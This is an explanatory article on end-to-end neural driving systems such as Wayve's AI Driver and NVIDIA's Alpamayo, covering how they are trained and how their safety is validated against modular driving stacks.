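# End-to-end driving models and how their safety is validated

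## End-to-end driving and the task of validating it

An end-to-end driver is a driving system trained as a single neural network that turns sensor data into a planned path for the next few seconds. The sensor data consists of camera images and, in some cars, readings from radar or lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses). The network may also produce outputs that people can read, such as a map of nearby vehicles, and it still counts as end-to-end if the training covers every step from sensors to path. Wayve, a London company founded in 2017, is the best-known firm built on this approach, and Tesla, Waymo and NVIDIA use it wholly or in part.

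The older design is the modular stack, in which separate parts handle perception (what is around the car), prediction (where those things will go next), planning (which path to take) and control (how to steer and brake along that path). Defined interfaces join the parts, so an engineer can read what each part passed to the next. Shirouzu, reporting for Reuters in July 2026, describes the traditional approach as a blend of AI, hand-written code and high-definition maps, which together fix in advance how the car should respond in different situations. A high-definition map is a detailed survey of a road's lanes, kerbs and signals, and someone has to make it and keep it current for the car to drive there.

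An end-to-end driving model learns its policy, the rule that maps what the car has sensed to what it does next, through training. Much of that training is imitation learning, in which the network learns to reproduce what human drivers did in recorded situations. The policy is stored in the network's numerical weights, not in written rules, so an engineer cannot look up what the car will do at an unfamiliar junction. Eiichi Akashi, technology chief of Nissan, a Wayve customer, told Reuters that Wayve's system is the most advanced but that it is "difficult to peer into it and see how it makes decisions". Validation therefore has to rely mostly on how the car behaves.

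### Who is responsible for the driving

A claim that a car drives safely means little unless it specifies the conditions in which it holds. Engineers call the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions a system is designed for its operational design domain (ODD). Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, a motorway system separate from Wayve's products, has an unusually precise ODD. Popa (2026) reports in *Mercedes-Benz is putting a British AI driver into its production cars* that Germany's motor transport authority cleared it for speeds up to 95 km/h in December 2024. The driver may look away from the road only in the right-hand motorway lane, behind a lead vehicle, at temperatures above 4 °C.

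SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving systems into six levels by how the person and the system divide the work.

| SAE level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or helps for a moment, as emergency braking does | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and watches the road |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road throughout and takes over when necessary |
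| 3 | Drives within its ODD | May look away, but must take over on request |
| 4 | Drives within its ODD and brings the car to a safe stop if something fails | Nothing; the driving seat may be empty |
| 5 | Drives wherever a human could | Nothing |

The most important division is between Levels 2 and 3. Systems up to Level 2 are driver assistance, and a person remains responsible even if they rarely touch the wheel. Level 3 and above is automated driving, where the system is responsible while it is running. Drive Pilot, a "conditionally automated" system, is at Level 3. Carmakers also use the labels "Level 2+" and "Level 2++" for hands-off systems that can handle more kinds of road. SAE defines neither label, and both refer to driver assistance.

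Driver assistance and automation need different safety evidence. Assistance relies on the software and the person supervising it together, so the evidence has to cover whether people stay attentive and can step in soon enough. As an example with invented numbers, if a system makes a dangerous error once every 10,000 km and the person catches 99 of every 100, one error gets through per million kilometres. Without the person, all 100 would. A good record under supervision is therefore weak evidence for driverless use unless someone also counts the errors that supervisors caught. The distinction is easy to miss because the same software can be used for both. For example, Wayve (2026) presents one foundation model, a large network trained on broad data, as the basis for products from Level 2+ to driverless Level 4.

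### Embodied AI and a short history

Wayve and others call this kind of work "embodied AI". Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world*, a 2025 profile in the Royal Academy of Engineering's magazine, explains the term as AI systems that can physically interact with the world. A driving network does this by moving a car, which changes the next camera image, whereas a chatbot only produces text. Alex Kendall, Wayve's co-founder and chief executive, sees cars as the starting point and expects similar AI to spread to manufacturing, healthcare and domestic robots. The term is broader than end-to-end driving, since a modular robotaxi also interacts physically with the world, and it applies whether or not a system is safe.

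Learning to drive from examples is an older idea than any of these companies. In 1989 Carnegie Mellon University had ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a van. According to *Imitation Learning for Vision-based Lane Keeping Assistance* (2017), the early Carnegie Mellon system learned mostly from artificial data and drove a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus, in sunshine, at 0.5 metres per second. Later work on ALVINN and a further project called DAVE used a method that has lasted. According to *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020), the researchers recorded the view from the front of a vehicle together with a human driver's steering commands, and trained a network on the pairs.

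NVIDIA, the chipmaker, pursued this approach with much larger networks. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) trained a convolutional network, a type suited to images, to turn the raw pixels from one front-facing camera into steering commands. The human steering angle was the only training signal, and the network learned to detect useful road features without labelled lane markings. It controlled only the steering, through a single output, 1/r, where r is the radius of the turn, so a straight road gives zero and a tighter bend gives a larger value. The lane-keeping paper reports that the car drove autonomously 98% of the time in NVIDIA's trials.

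The division of work among that network's layers is directly relevant to validation. Its designers intended five convolutional layers to extract features from the image and three further layers to act as the steering controller. But training adjusted all the layers together, and *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers* (2017) acknowledges that there is no hard boundary between the parts that extract features and the parts that control.

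Kendall and Amar Shah, then doctoral students at Cambridge, founded Wayve in 2017, when most self-driving systems still ran on hand-coded rules. The next year the company demonstrated a car that learned to follow a lane in a day. *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2018) used reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward, rather than copying recorded drivers. The network started from random settings, worked from a single camera image and learned within a handful of training episodes, with all the computation on board. It was the first deep reinforcement learning system to drive a real car. However, lane following is a small part of driving, and the result concerned how fast a car can learn rather than how safely it drives afterwards.

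Tesla moved to an end-to-end model later, with version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, which began reaching customers around the start of 2024. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, now also uses end-to-end AI but combines it with rules-based code and maps. It told Reuters, "End-to-end models aren't enough to guarantee safety at scale." Wayve takes the opposite view, and both companies have a commercial interest in their positions. Siddartha Khastgir, a professor of safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, expects end-to-end systems to be quicker to develop and deploy but declined to call either technology safer.

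### Wayve's product and its customers

Wayve licenses its software, the AI Driver, to carmakers and fleet owners and does not build cars itself. The software runs on the vehicle's own computers without high-definition maps, though the version for Mercedes-Benz connects to the carmaker's map interfaces. The sensors also vary between vehicles. Lambert (2026), in *Mercedes-Benz signs deal to put Wayve AI Driver in cars within*, reports that Tesla relies on cameras alone, while Wayve added radar in its latest system. Nissan's version will combine cameras, radar and lidar. This flexibility is the product's selling point, but it complicates validation, because different cars and sensors give the network different inputs, and results from one vehicle may not hold for another.

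Wayve's main evidence that its software works in unfamiliar places is a 2025 tour. The company says it drove in more than 500 cities in Europe, North America and Japan without first tuning the model to any of them. It reports having no earlier local data for 219 of the cities and less than 10 km of local driving for another 260. If this is accurate, the policy does not depend on having memorised particular streets. But Wayve's announcement does not give the number of times a person had to intervene, so the tour provides little evidence about how safe the driving was.

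Four companies have signed up to use the AI Driver, on different terms. Nissan was the first of the carmakers to commit. Nissan Insider's *Nissan and Wayve sign agreements to deliver next-generation driver assistance technology* (2025) describes definitive agreements to build the software into ProPILOT, Nissan's driver-assistance range, with the first model due in Japan in fiscal year 2027. Shirouzu identifies that model as the Elgrand, a minivan. Mercedes-Benz signed a production agreement in September 2026 for point-to-point assistance in cities and on motorways, to begin within two years. Its announcement, as Lambert points out, gave no SAE level, models or firmer date, but the word "assistance" means that the driver stays responsible. Stellantis, the maker of Jeep, plans a hands-free but supervised Level 2++ system, and Business Motoring's *Stellantis and Wayve to integrate AI Driver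 to STLA AutoDrive platform* reports that the first integration is planned for North America in 2028.

All three of those products are driver assistance. Wayve is pursuing automated driving with Uber, which intends to own and operate fleets of Wayve-driven robotaxis in more than ten markets. In June 2026, Stellantis (2026) announced that it would explore Level 4 robotaxis with the two companies under a non-binding memorandum. Wayve (2026) announced that a London service opened to Uber riders on 3 September. The service started with 15 cars, each of which must carry a safety driver until the authorities permit journeys without one, according to UA.News' *Uber launches Britain's first autonomous taxi service in London*. News On Japan's *Tokyo Plans Self-Driving Ride Trial This Year* (2026) reports that a trial in Tokyo is due by the end of 2026. Driverless operation is therefore still a plan.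 Phil Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon, told Reuters that he expects the safe deployment of driverless systems across the United States to take at least another decade.

Nissan, Mercedes-Benz, Stellantis and Uber invested in Wayve in its February 2026 funding round, which valued the company at $8.6 billion. They have presumably examined the software closely, but their praise for it in joint press releases is not independent evidence.

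### What there is to validate, and in what order

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks that it is safe in use. According to the profile in Ingenia, Wayve's model in the company's early days would have to process tens of millions of numbers ten times a second. A bench test can verify whether the car's computer keeps up that rate, but engineers must also validate that the resulting path is safe when, for example, a child steps from between two parked vans. In a modular stack, engineers can specify the distance at which perception must detect a pedestrian and test that part alone. NVIDIA's steering network already had no cleanly separate part like this to test, and no specification covers most of what an end-to-end driver should do, so engineers have to rely more on validation.

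The tests are either open-loop or closed-loop. In an open-loop test, engineers feed the network a recorded drive and score its output, for instance by its distance from what the human driver did, but the output does not affect what happens next. If the network steers slightly too far left, the next frame still shows the view from where the human driver was. In a closed-loop test, run in a simulator or on a road, the network's actions do change what comes next. The same error now moves the car slightly left, the next image shows the lane from there, and the network either corrects itself or drifts further into positions that were rare in its training data. Open-loop tests are cheap and easy to repeat, but they cannot show whether small errors would be corrected or grow.

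For any of this testing to count, somebody must first decide how safe the system has to be and in which ODD. The tests then progress roughly from cheap ones that put nobody at risk to expensive ones on public roads. Engineers score a model on recorded drives, run it in simulation, and search for the long tail, the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together account for much of the risk. They can add runtime checks, which are components in the car that are separate from the policy and can veto its path. They then test the car on public roads, at first with a safety operator, a trained person in the driving seat who can take over. The developer assembles the results into a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use, and regulators judge the system under national or UN rules.

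The model also changes over time. In a November 2026 announcement by CoreWeave, which supplies cloud computing for Wayve's training, Wayve's engineering chief Silvius Rus says the company continuously gathers driving data, trains on it, evaluates the result and deploys only what outperforms the version already on the road. Each deployment puts a new policy in the car, and the developer has to work out how much of the evidence about the old one still applies.

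## How an end-to-end driver is built and trained

An end-to-end driver recalculates its path several times a second. Wayve has not published how its production network works, so the example here is a research model that NVIDIA describes in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025). The figures for NVIDIA's model do not apply to Wayve's system.

### One decision cycle

The cycle begins with the sensors. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Kendall says a typical self-driving car has a dozen cameras of several megapixels each, radar, and sometimes lidar. Cars often carry fewer sensors than this. Dickmann (2025), in *Wayve's Embodied AI in Leonberg*, describes a ride in a Wayve test car with cameras all round, radar at the front, no lidar, and a rack of NVIDIA processors under the boot floor. The Alpamayo-R1 experiments used only two cameras, one wide-angle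 and one telephoto, both facing forwards.

An encoder then compresses the images into tokens, which are short lists of numbers that each summarise a small patch of the picture. Alpamayo-R1's encoder turns an image of 448 by 280 pixels into 160 tokens. Images from seven such cameras would become 1,120 tokens for a single instant. Too many tokens make the network too slow to drive with, so NVIDIA also tried an encoder that first merges the images from all the cameras into one three-dimensional representation and then produces 288 tokens, however many cameras there are. A common alternative is a bird's-eye view, a grid of the scene as seen from above. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), explains that this view is appealing because lanes, vehicles and free space all share one set of coordinates, close to those in which the car has to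 plan. Radar and lidar readings fit easily into such a grid because they already include distances.

The network receives recent frames and a record of the car's own motion along with the current image, because a still image does not show which way a cyclist is moving or that a child walked behind a parked van a second ago. In Alpamayo-R1, the frames and motion record cover the past two seconds.

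The network also needs the route, because the same view of a junction calls for different actions depending on whether the car should turn or go straight on. Alpamayo-R1 can take the route as an additional input. NVIDIA measured how much this helps on recorded drives, using a small version of the model with 0.5 billion parameters (weights). The model proposed six paths for each scene, and without the route, the closest was on average 0.955 metres from the human driver's path over six seconds. Adding the route reduced this distance to 0.794 metres.

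The model outputs the path as 64 pairs of numbers, one for each tenth of a second. Each pair is an acceleration and a curvature, the same 1/r that NVIDIA's 2016 network used for steering. Simple physics converts the pairs into positions. At 10 metres per second on a bend with a 50-metre radius, for example, the car's heading turns by about 1.1 degrees per step. NVIDIA chose this format because noise in the recorded positions made training directly on them less reliable.

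A controller turns the path into steering, throttle and brake commands. It follows only the beginning of each path because a new one soon replaces it. On a powerful graphics card, Alpamayo-R1 took 99 milliseconds for the whole calculation, just under the usual target of 100. Generating a short written explanation of the decision took about 70 milliseconds, and generating the path took fewer than 9. A car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres in 99 milliseconds, so even a fast network's path is based on a slightly outdated view.

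### The imitation loss and the trouble with averages

Imitation learning needs a measure of how far the network's path is from the human driver's. For a network that outputs a single path directly, which engineers call regression, a common imitation loss is

L(θ) = average over recorded moments of Σₖ ‖p̂ₖ − pₖ‖²

Here pₖ is the position of the human-driven car k steps later, p̂ₖ is the position the network predicts for that step, and θ denotes the network's weights. Training adjusts θ to reduce L.

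This loss works poorly when there is more than one good path. Suppose a skip stands in the middle of a wide road, and half the recorded drivers pass 1.5 metres to the left of its centre and half pass 1.5 metres to the right. A network that always goes left has an error of 0 on half the examples and 3 metres on the rest, so its average squared error is 4.5. A network that drives straight at the skip is 1.5 metres off every time, so its average is 2.25, the lowest possible, even though no driver took that path. Guan and colleagues add that a recorded path is one driver's choice on one occasion, so this kind of loss also penalises a network for choosing a different path that is just as safe.

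To avoid this, the network can score a set of candidate paths. It can give "pass left" and "pass right" a probability of about one half each and "straight on" almost none, and the car then takes one of the two good paths. This works only if the candidates include a suitable path and the scores rank the safe paths highest.

The other main approach is diffusion, which generates a path out of random noise. Alpamayo uses a close relative called flow matching, and *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) gives its training rule. Training blends the human driver's accelerations and curvatures, a, with a set of random numbers, n, to give z = (1 − t)n + ta, where t is a random fraction between 0 and 1. The network receives z, t and the scene, and learns to predict a − n, the direction from the noise to the human's driving. On the road, it starts from pure noise and takes small steps in the directions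 it predicts, ten by default. One set of random numbers can lead to the path on the left and another to the path on the right, so the network doesn't have to average them.

NVIDIA compared two versions of a driving model of the same size, one that generated the path with flow matching and one that generated it one token at a time. With flow matching, 97% of paths stayed within a comfortable range of acceleration, compared with 44% for the token-based version. In simulation, the car averaged 1.27 km between at-fault events with flow matching and 0.59 km without it.

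A method that can generate several good paths can also generate a bad one, so the system still needs a way to choose among them. According to *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026), the code NVIDIA released generates a single path by default, which leaves no alternatives to compare it with.

### Why small errors compound

If a network is trained only on human driving, its errors on the road can lead it into situations that the training data barely covers, whichever of these outputs it produces.

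A short calculation puts an upper limit on the problem. Let e be the rate at which the network departs from what the human would have done, measured on the human's own drives. Let T be the number of decisions in a journey, and let each step carry a penalty of at most 1, where 1 is the worst possible outcome. Until its first error, the network faces the same situations the human did, so the chance that this error comes at any given step is at most e on average. After that error, the car may be somewhere no recorded driver ever was, and in the worst case it does badly at every remaining step, of which there are at most T. Each step therefore adds at most e × T to the expected penalty on average, and all T steps together add at most eT².

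Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, take this result from earlier work by Ross and Bagnell, and note that in some problems the cost really does grow with the square of T. They then show how to do better. Their method, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), works as follows:

1. An expert drives, and the network trains on the recordings.
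2. The network drives, or shares the driving with the expert, and reaches situations of its own making.
3. The expert labels each of those situations with the right action.
4. The network trains again on all the data so far, and the process returns to step 2.

The error rate e now refers to situations that the network itself reaches, which helps limit the total penalty for driving errors. If the network drives the first part of a journey and the expert drives the rest, moving the handover one step later can increase the penalty only if the network departs from the expert at that step, which happens at rate e. If one wrong action can add at most u to the penalty when the expert takes over straight afterwards, moving the handover through all T steps adds at most uTe. If the expert can recover quickly, u is a small constant and the bound grows as eT.

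Suppose a car makes ten decisions a second for one minute, so T = 600, and e = 0.0001. With plain imitation, the bound on the extra cost is 0.0001 × 600² = 36. If the network is trained on its own situations and u = 1, the bound is 0.0001 × 600 = 0.06. Over two minutes, the bounds become 144 and 0.12.

These numbers are upper limits, not forecasts. A bound of 36 does not mean 36 accidents in a minute, because an "error" here is any departure from the expert's action, and most of those are harmless on a road with room to spare. Nor does the comparison show that DAgger makes a car 600 times safer, because e is measured in different situations for each bound, and a network may well make more errors in the unfamiliar ones. The better bound also depends on u staying small. A car that drifts 20 centimetres can steer back, but if it pulls out in front of a lorry, even an expert may be unable to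 save it. In the worst case u is as large as T, and the advantage disappears.

### Braking because the car is already braking

Imitation can also fail because the network picks up on the wrong cue. Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine described this problem, causal confusion, in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019). In their example, the camera can see a brake indicator on the dashboard that lights up whenever the human driver brakes, so a network can predict braking from the light and ignore the pedestrian the driver braked for.

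The car's own past motion can have the same effect. Suppose a human driver brakes for three seconds at a time, which is 30 frames at ten frames a second. A network that repeats whatever the car was doing in the previous frame will be right on 29 of them and wrong only on the first, when braking has to begin. It will therefore do very well on recorded data. On the road, nobody starts the braking for it, so it would not stop for the pedestrian at all.

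More recordings of the same kind do not help, because the misleading pattern holds in all of them. Extra inputs can make the driving worse by offering more shortcuts. Guan and colleagues warn that modern networks may still rely on the car's own motion or the route and use too little of what the cameras show. Engineers can test for this by hiding the motion history, or by running the network in simulation and checking whether it ever starts to brake.

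Developers can also give more weight to the most important moments. For its reasoning data, NVIDIA picked out the points at which the driver had to react to something. It placed the labelled frame about half a second before the car began to slow down or swerve, when the evidence for the decision was already in view. This makes the labels more informative, but it does not prove that the trained network uses the right cue.

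### Training beyond the recordings

An easy remedy for compounding errors is to alter the recorded data. Engineers shift the car sideways or turn it slightly, then supply a path that leads back to the lane. NVIDIA's 2016 steering network learned this from extra cameras mounted to the left and right, whose images looked as though the car had drifted. ChauffeurNet, a 2019 design that Guan and colleagues discuss, added artificial disturbances to human driving, along with extra training penalties. But altered data covers only the disturbances engineers thought to add, and the network's own errors may look different.

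Corrections by safety operators come closer to DAgger, because the network's own driving leads to the situations in which the operator acts. Ingenia reports that Wayve's first system learned from camera footage and occasional corrections by a safety driver, and that with less than 40 hours of driving data from Cambridge it could soon drive round the block and respond to traffic lights. A takeover still gives less information than DAgger requires, because it shows what the person did after stepping in and leaves the many moments before that unlabelled. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on video games, where crashes are harmless, but nobody can let a weak policy run into danger on a public road to collect examples.

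Another remedy is reinforcement learning, which Wayve used for its 2018 lane-following car. The company also tried it in simulation that year. Kendall told Sequoia Capital that Wayve built a 100,000-parameter network to predict a 30-by-3-pixel image of the road ahead, then trained a driving policy in that simulation. Wayve's GAIA models are much larger successors to that simulator.

Alpamayo-R1 uses reinforcement learning as the final stage of training, after imitation. The network produces several outputs for the same recorded scene, and training shifts it towards those that score above the group's average. Another term in the training objective keeps it from moving too far from the network that imitation produced. The score penalises collisions, sudden changes in acceleration and distance from the human driver's path. It also rewards good written reasoning and agreement between that reasoning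 and the planned path.

| Training | Average distance from the human's path | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| Plus reward for reasoning | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| Plus rewards for reasoning and agreement | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| Plus all rewards, including safety | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

The results depend on what the score includes. When NVIDIA rewarded only the reasoning, the explanations improved, but the model's path moved further from the human driver's and matched the explanations less often. Close encounters fell most when the score penalised unsafe paths directly.

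This stage does not remove compounding errors, because the scenes are recordings. A path that would hit another car loses points, but the network never has to continue from where that path would have left it. Training it to do so requires a simulator that responds to the car. NVIDIA (2026) announced such a system, AlpaGym, in June 2026. It trains driving models on the consequences of their decisions in simulation. The policy can then practise recovery without risk to anyone, but what it learns depends on how closely the simulator matches real roads and on what the score leaves out.

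### From steering networks to reasoning models

The early networks that turned camera images into steering could not take a route as input. Conditional imitation learning, published in 2018, added a command such as "turn left" to the camera image, so that one network could take different exits from the same junction. Its developers tested it in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The commands made the car controllable but did not address drift, since the training data was still human driving.

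MILE, from Wayve researchers in 2022, learned a world model and a driving policy together from recorded expert driving in the CARLA simulator. It had to predict both how the scene would change and what the driver would do. Guan and colleagues see work of this kind as a shift from learning which action the expert took to learning what would follow from each possible action. MILE's results come from a research model in simulation and are not evidence about the AI Driver that Wayve sells.

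UniAD followed in 2023 and made intermediate outputs part of end-to-end training. Its network detects and tracks road users, maps lanes, and predicts how others will move and which space they will occupy. It is trained so that all of these tasks help plan the final path. Guan and colleagues call UniAD a turning point but classify the evidence for its planning as limited, because it comes mainly from open-loop tests.

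The latest designs are vision-language-action models, which combine a network pre-trained on images and text with a part that produces driving paths. Alpamayo-R1 starts from Cosmos-Reason, a model that NVIDIA trained to answer questions about physical scenes. NVIDIA first taught it to produce paths, then trained it on 700,000 video segments, each labelled with a driving decision and its causes, and finished with reinforcement learning. The driving data totalled 80,000 hours from 25 countries.

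NVIDIA says the reasoning reduced failures in simulation, but the evidence is uneven. In 75 difficult scenarios, a version with reasoning left the road in 11% of runs, compared with 17% for one that output only a path. The claimed 25% reduction in close encounters is a drop from 4% (±3 percentage points) to 3% (±2 percentage points), a difference of about one scenario in 75 that could easily be chance.

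Making models larger has brought modest gains so far. Alpamayo 2 Super, which NVIDIA released in 2026, has 34 billion parameters and accepts up to seven cameras. Its core is three times as large as earlier Alpamayo models, according to NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training*. On difficult recorded scenes, its path error was 0.911 metres, compared with 0.916 for the earlier Alpamayo 1.5 Nano. In simulation, it averaged 1.50 km between failures, compared with 1.37 km for the Nano, though the margins of error overlap.

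NVIDIA intends developers to use this model as a teacher for the smaller networks that would run in a car, a process called distillation. 日経ビジネス電子版 Special's *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026), a Japanese account of an industry event in September, puts the in-car version at about 2 billion parameters, with an arbitration layer that chooses between its path and one from a conventional stack. The in-car version needs its own testing because it has less than a tenth of the original model's parameters.

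### What Wayve has disclosed

Kendall told Sequoia Capital that about 50 developers at Wayve work on one main production model. Wayve trains it on data from cars with different combinations of cameras, radar and lidar. The data comes from dash cams, vehicle fleets, carmakers and robot operators. Software searches it for unusual events and situations the model handles badly. Wayve uses local data to adapt the model to a new country. *Wayve's latest data makes the case for generalizable AI driving* (James, 2025) reports Wayve's claim that 500 hours of American driving brought the model's performance there close to the level it had reached in Britain.

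Kendall also says that training with world models has produced behaviour that nobody programmed, such as edging forward at a junction when the car's view is blocked. It is plausible that world models are the cause, but human drivers do the same thing, so the car could also have learned it through ordinary imitation. Comparing models trained with and without world models would help settle the question.

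In Claims Journal's *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (2026), Shirouzu writes that Wayve's system produces a "safety map" of the traffic around it and identifies safe paths. This suggests that the network outputs more than a single path, but it does not show whether the map limits the choice of path or only accompanies it.

Wayve has not published the production model's size, layers, training losses or mix of imitation and reinforcement learning. It has not explained how the model generates paths or chooses between them, or how the company tests for causal confusion. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which weaknesses of imitation learning the AI Driver still has.

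## How it differs from a modular stack

Suppose a car is driving at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van 15 metres ahead. If the car brakes at 6 metres per second squared, it needs 10² / (2 × 6) = 8.3 metres to stop. That leaves 6.7 metres, or two-thirds of a second, for the software to react. This invented example can be used to compare how engineers would specify, test and repair an end-to-end model and a modular stack.

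### The pedestrian in a modular stack

Engineers can allow the whole stack half a second and divide that time among the modules.

| Module | Output | Example requirement | How to test it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | "Pedestrian, 15 m ahead, walking left at 1.5 m/s" | List any half-visible pedestrian within 0.2 s | Recorded images with labelled pedestrians |
| Prediction | Where the pedestrian may be over the next 3 s | Within 0.1 s, cover the true position in 95% of cases | Recorded movements of real pedestrians |
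| Planning | A path that brakes hard | Within 0.1 s, choose a path that avoids the predicted area, if one exists | Made-up lists of objects, with no images |
| Control | Brake pressure | Reach full braking within 0.1 s | A test track, with no pedestrian |

If every module meets its requirement, the car travels 5 metres before it brakes and stops 1.7 metres short of the pedestrian.

Now suppose the car hits the pedestrian at 4 metres per second. The recorded messages between modules show that perception first listed the pedestrian after 0.5 seconds instead of 0.2. The extra delay used up 3 metres of braking distance, which accounts for the speed at impact. To confirm this, engineers can replay the recording with the pedestrian added to the list at 0.2 seconds. If the planner then brakes in time, they can work on perception without changing the other three modules.

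*Driving The Long Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026), published by Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance systems, gives a realistic example of such a fault. It describes an in-house AI tool that examines a model's failures and proposes causes. In one case, the proposed cause was that the model needed to see head, torso and legs in the usual arrangement, and gave too little weight to people whose legs or head were out of view. A person half behind a van could trigger this fault. The tool then searches for similar images, with queries such as "torso visible, no legs", checks that the failure recurs and passes the images on for training.

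The faulty part in that example is also a neural network, and nobody can tell from its weights why it missed a pedestrian. Kendall told Sequoia Capital that established developers also use deep learning for perception, and perhaps for every component, with hand-built interfaces between them. The two designs therefore differ in degree. The interfaces in a modular stack let engineers trace a missed pedestrian to a particular network, even if they can't tell why that network failed.

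A modular car can pass every module test and still be unsafe. Perception may place a pedestrian 40 centimetres too far to the right, which is within its tolerance. Prediction may then estimate a 45% chance that the pedestrian will cross, and a planner that brakes only above 50% will not brake. Fixing a detector can also make it produce more false alarms, and an unchanged planner will brake for them. Engineers still have to test the whole car, but they start with much more information about its parts than they would with an end-to-end model.

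### The pedestrian in an end-to-end driver

An end-to-end driver can meet the same overall requirement to stop for a pedestrian who appears 15 metres ahead when the car is travelling at 36 km/h. Engineers can test that in simulation or with a dummy on a track. But they cannot allot 0.2 seconds to perception, because no point in the network marks where perception ends.

After a collision, the recording contains the camera images, the route, the car's motion, the planned paths and possibly the network's internal values, which have no assigned meaning. Engineers can see that the planned path kept a constant speed for 0.8 seconds, but several causes could explain this. The network may not have detected the pedestrian. It may have relied on the car's own steady motion, an example of the causal confusion that de Haan and colleagues described. Or the training data may contain many drivers who kept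 going because the pedestrian in front of them stopped. More images of half-hidden people would help with the first cause but do little for the other two.

Engineers can narrow down the cause by editing the images to make the pedestrian appear earlier, remove the van or hide the motion history, then seeing how the path changes. This takes many runs, and they have to infer the cause from the pattern of results because no log entry records it.

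The repair is also harder to confine to one behaviour, because further training can alter any of the network's weights. A better response to pedestrians may come with worse behaviour at roundabouts. In *Are we on the edge of a “ChatGPT moment” for autonomous driving?*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2023) called end-to-end systems "an engineering nightmare" for this reason. Their evidence was that GPT-4, a language model, had got worse at some tasks as its developer tried to improve it. This shows that the problem can occur, but not how often it does in driving.

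Their other objection is about policy choices. Driving slowly past parked vehicles protects a child who runs out, but driving too slowly holds up everyone else, and they argue that society should have a say in the balance through regulation. In a modular planner, this balance can be an explicit rule. For example, a rule that the car must be able to stop for anyone who emerges 8 metres ahead would limit its speed to about 26 km/h, given the reaction time and braking above. A regulator could read that rule and ask for a stricter one. An end-to-end model's speed depends on how the drivers in its training data behaved and on any rewards used in training. Engineers can measure the speed, but to change it they usually have to retrain the network or limit its output from outside.

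### What the interfaces throw away

Before a pedestrian steps out from behind a van, the camera may show their feet under it or their shadow on the road. The planner in a modular stack receives a list of objects, which has no entry for a shadow that might be a person's. An end-to-end model plans without such a list, so it can learn to slow down at these signs if its training data contains enough examples.

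Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz (2024), in *Autonomous decisions*, accept that this is a real advantage and describe the choice as a trade-off between bias and variance. Bias is error from a design that cannot represent everything that matters, such as the shadow. Variance is error from fitting the training examples too closely, which makes the system fail on new ones. Removing the interface reduces bias but increases variance, so the system needs more data.

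Joint training, in which engineers train the whole network on the final path, also gives more weight to errors that affect that path. A detector's usual score, by contrast, counts a 30-centimetre error equally for a pedestrian in the car's path and for one on the far pavement, although only the first is likely to matter. Guan and colleagues list this mismatch among the weaknesses of modular stacks, along with predictions that the planner cannot use and information that arrives late or in too coarse a form.

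End-to-end driving models also need fewer hand-written rules. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's AI chief, gave this as the reason Tesla changed its design, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. He said the modular approach was "so much easier to debug" but that "codifying human values was really difficult". An example might be deciding how far to cross the centre line to give a van more room when another car is approaching.

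However, Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz point out that some of the rules move into the code that selects training data. Human drivers often roll through stop signs, so Tesla had to remove those examples to keep its network from copying them. A mistake in that code can affect the driving as much as a mistake in a planner, and they think it may be harder to find.

The main drawback of end-to-end training is the amount of data it needs. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016), in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*, constructed cases in which an end-to-end system needs exponentially more examples than one with meaningful parts. Their later paper, *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (2026), gives a simpler argument. If a rare event makes up a share p of T training examples, the useful signal about it grows in proportion to pT. Ordinary driving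 adds noise, because several actions are acceptable but the recording contains only one, and this noise grows with √T. The signal exceeds the noise only when p√T is large enough, so T has to grow with 1/p², and an event ten times rarer needs a hundred times as much data.

They derived this for a very simple network with one hidden layer, and they say it does not mean end-to-end learning cannot work. The noise comes from ambiguous labels, and whether a pedestrian is present is much less ambiguous than how a driver should act. The result therefore supports training a network to identify pedestrians as well as to drive, which an end-to-end model can do without separate modules.

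### Decoded intermediate outputs

Many end-to-end driving models also output what they detect around the car. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz describe a network with a shared body and two output branches, one for the vehicle's controls and one for the surrounding vehicles, people and lanes. The second branch reduces the data the system needs because it can learn from a rare farm vehicle at the roadside as well as one directly in front of the car, and the roadside case is far more common. Engineers can also inspect this branch's output.

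In the collision above, if the second branch's output did not show the pedestrian, that would suggest the network never detected the person. If it did show the pedestrian, engineers would learn less, because the two branches share information but nothing forces the driving branch to use what the other displays. The driving branch can plan a path straight ahead even when the pedestrian is clearly visible on the display.

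Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system whose components pass learned numerical codes to each other, so training can adjust them all together. The network also outputs objects, their attributes and a road layout, which Waymo uses to check paths while the car is driving. This check can stop an unsafe path even if the component that proposed it took no account of a pedestrian, but only if the network has detected the pedestrian.

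### Explanations in words

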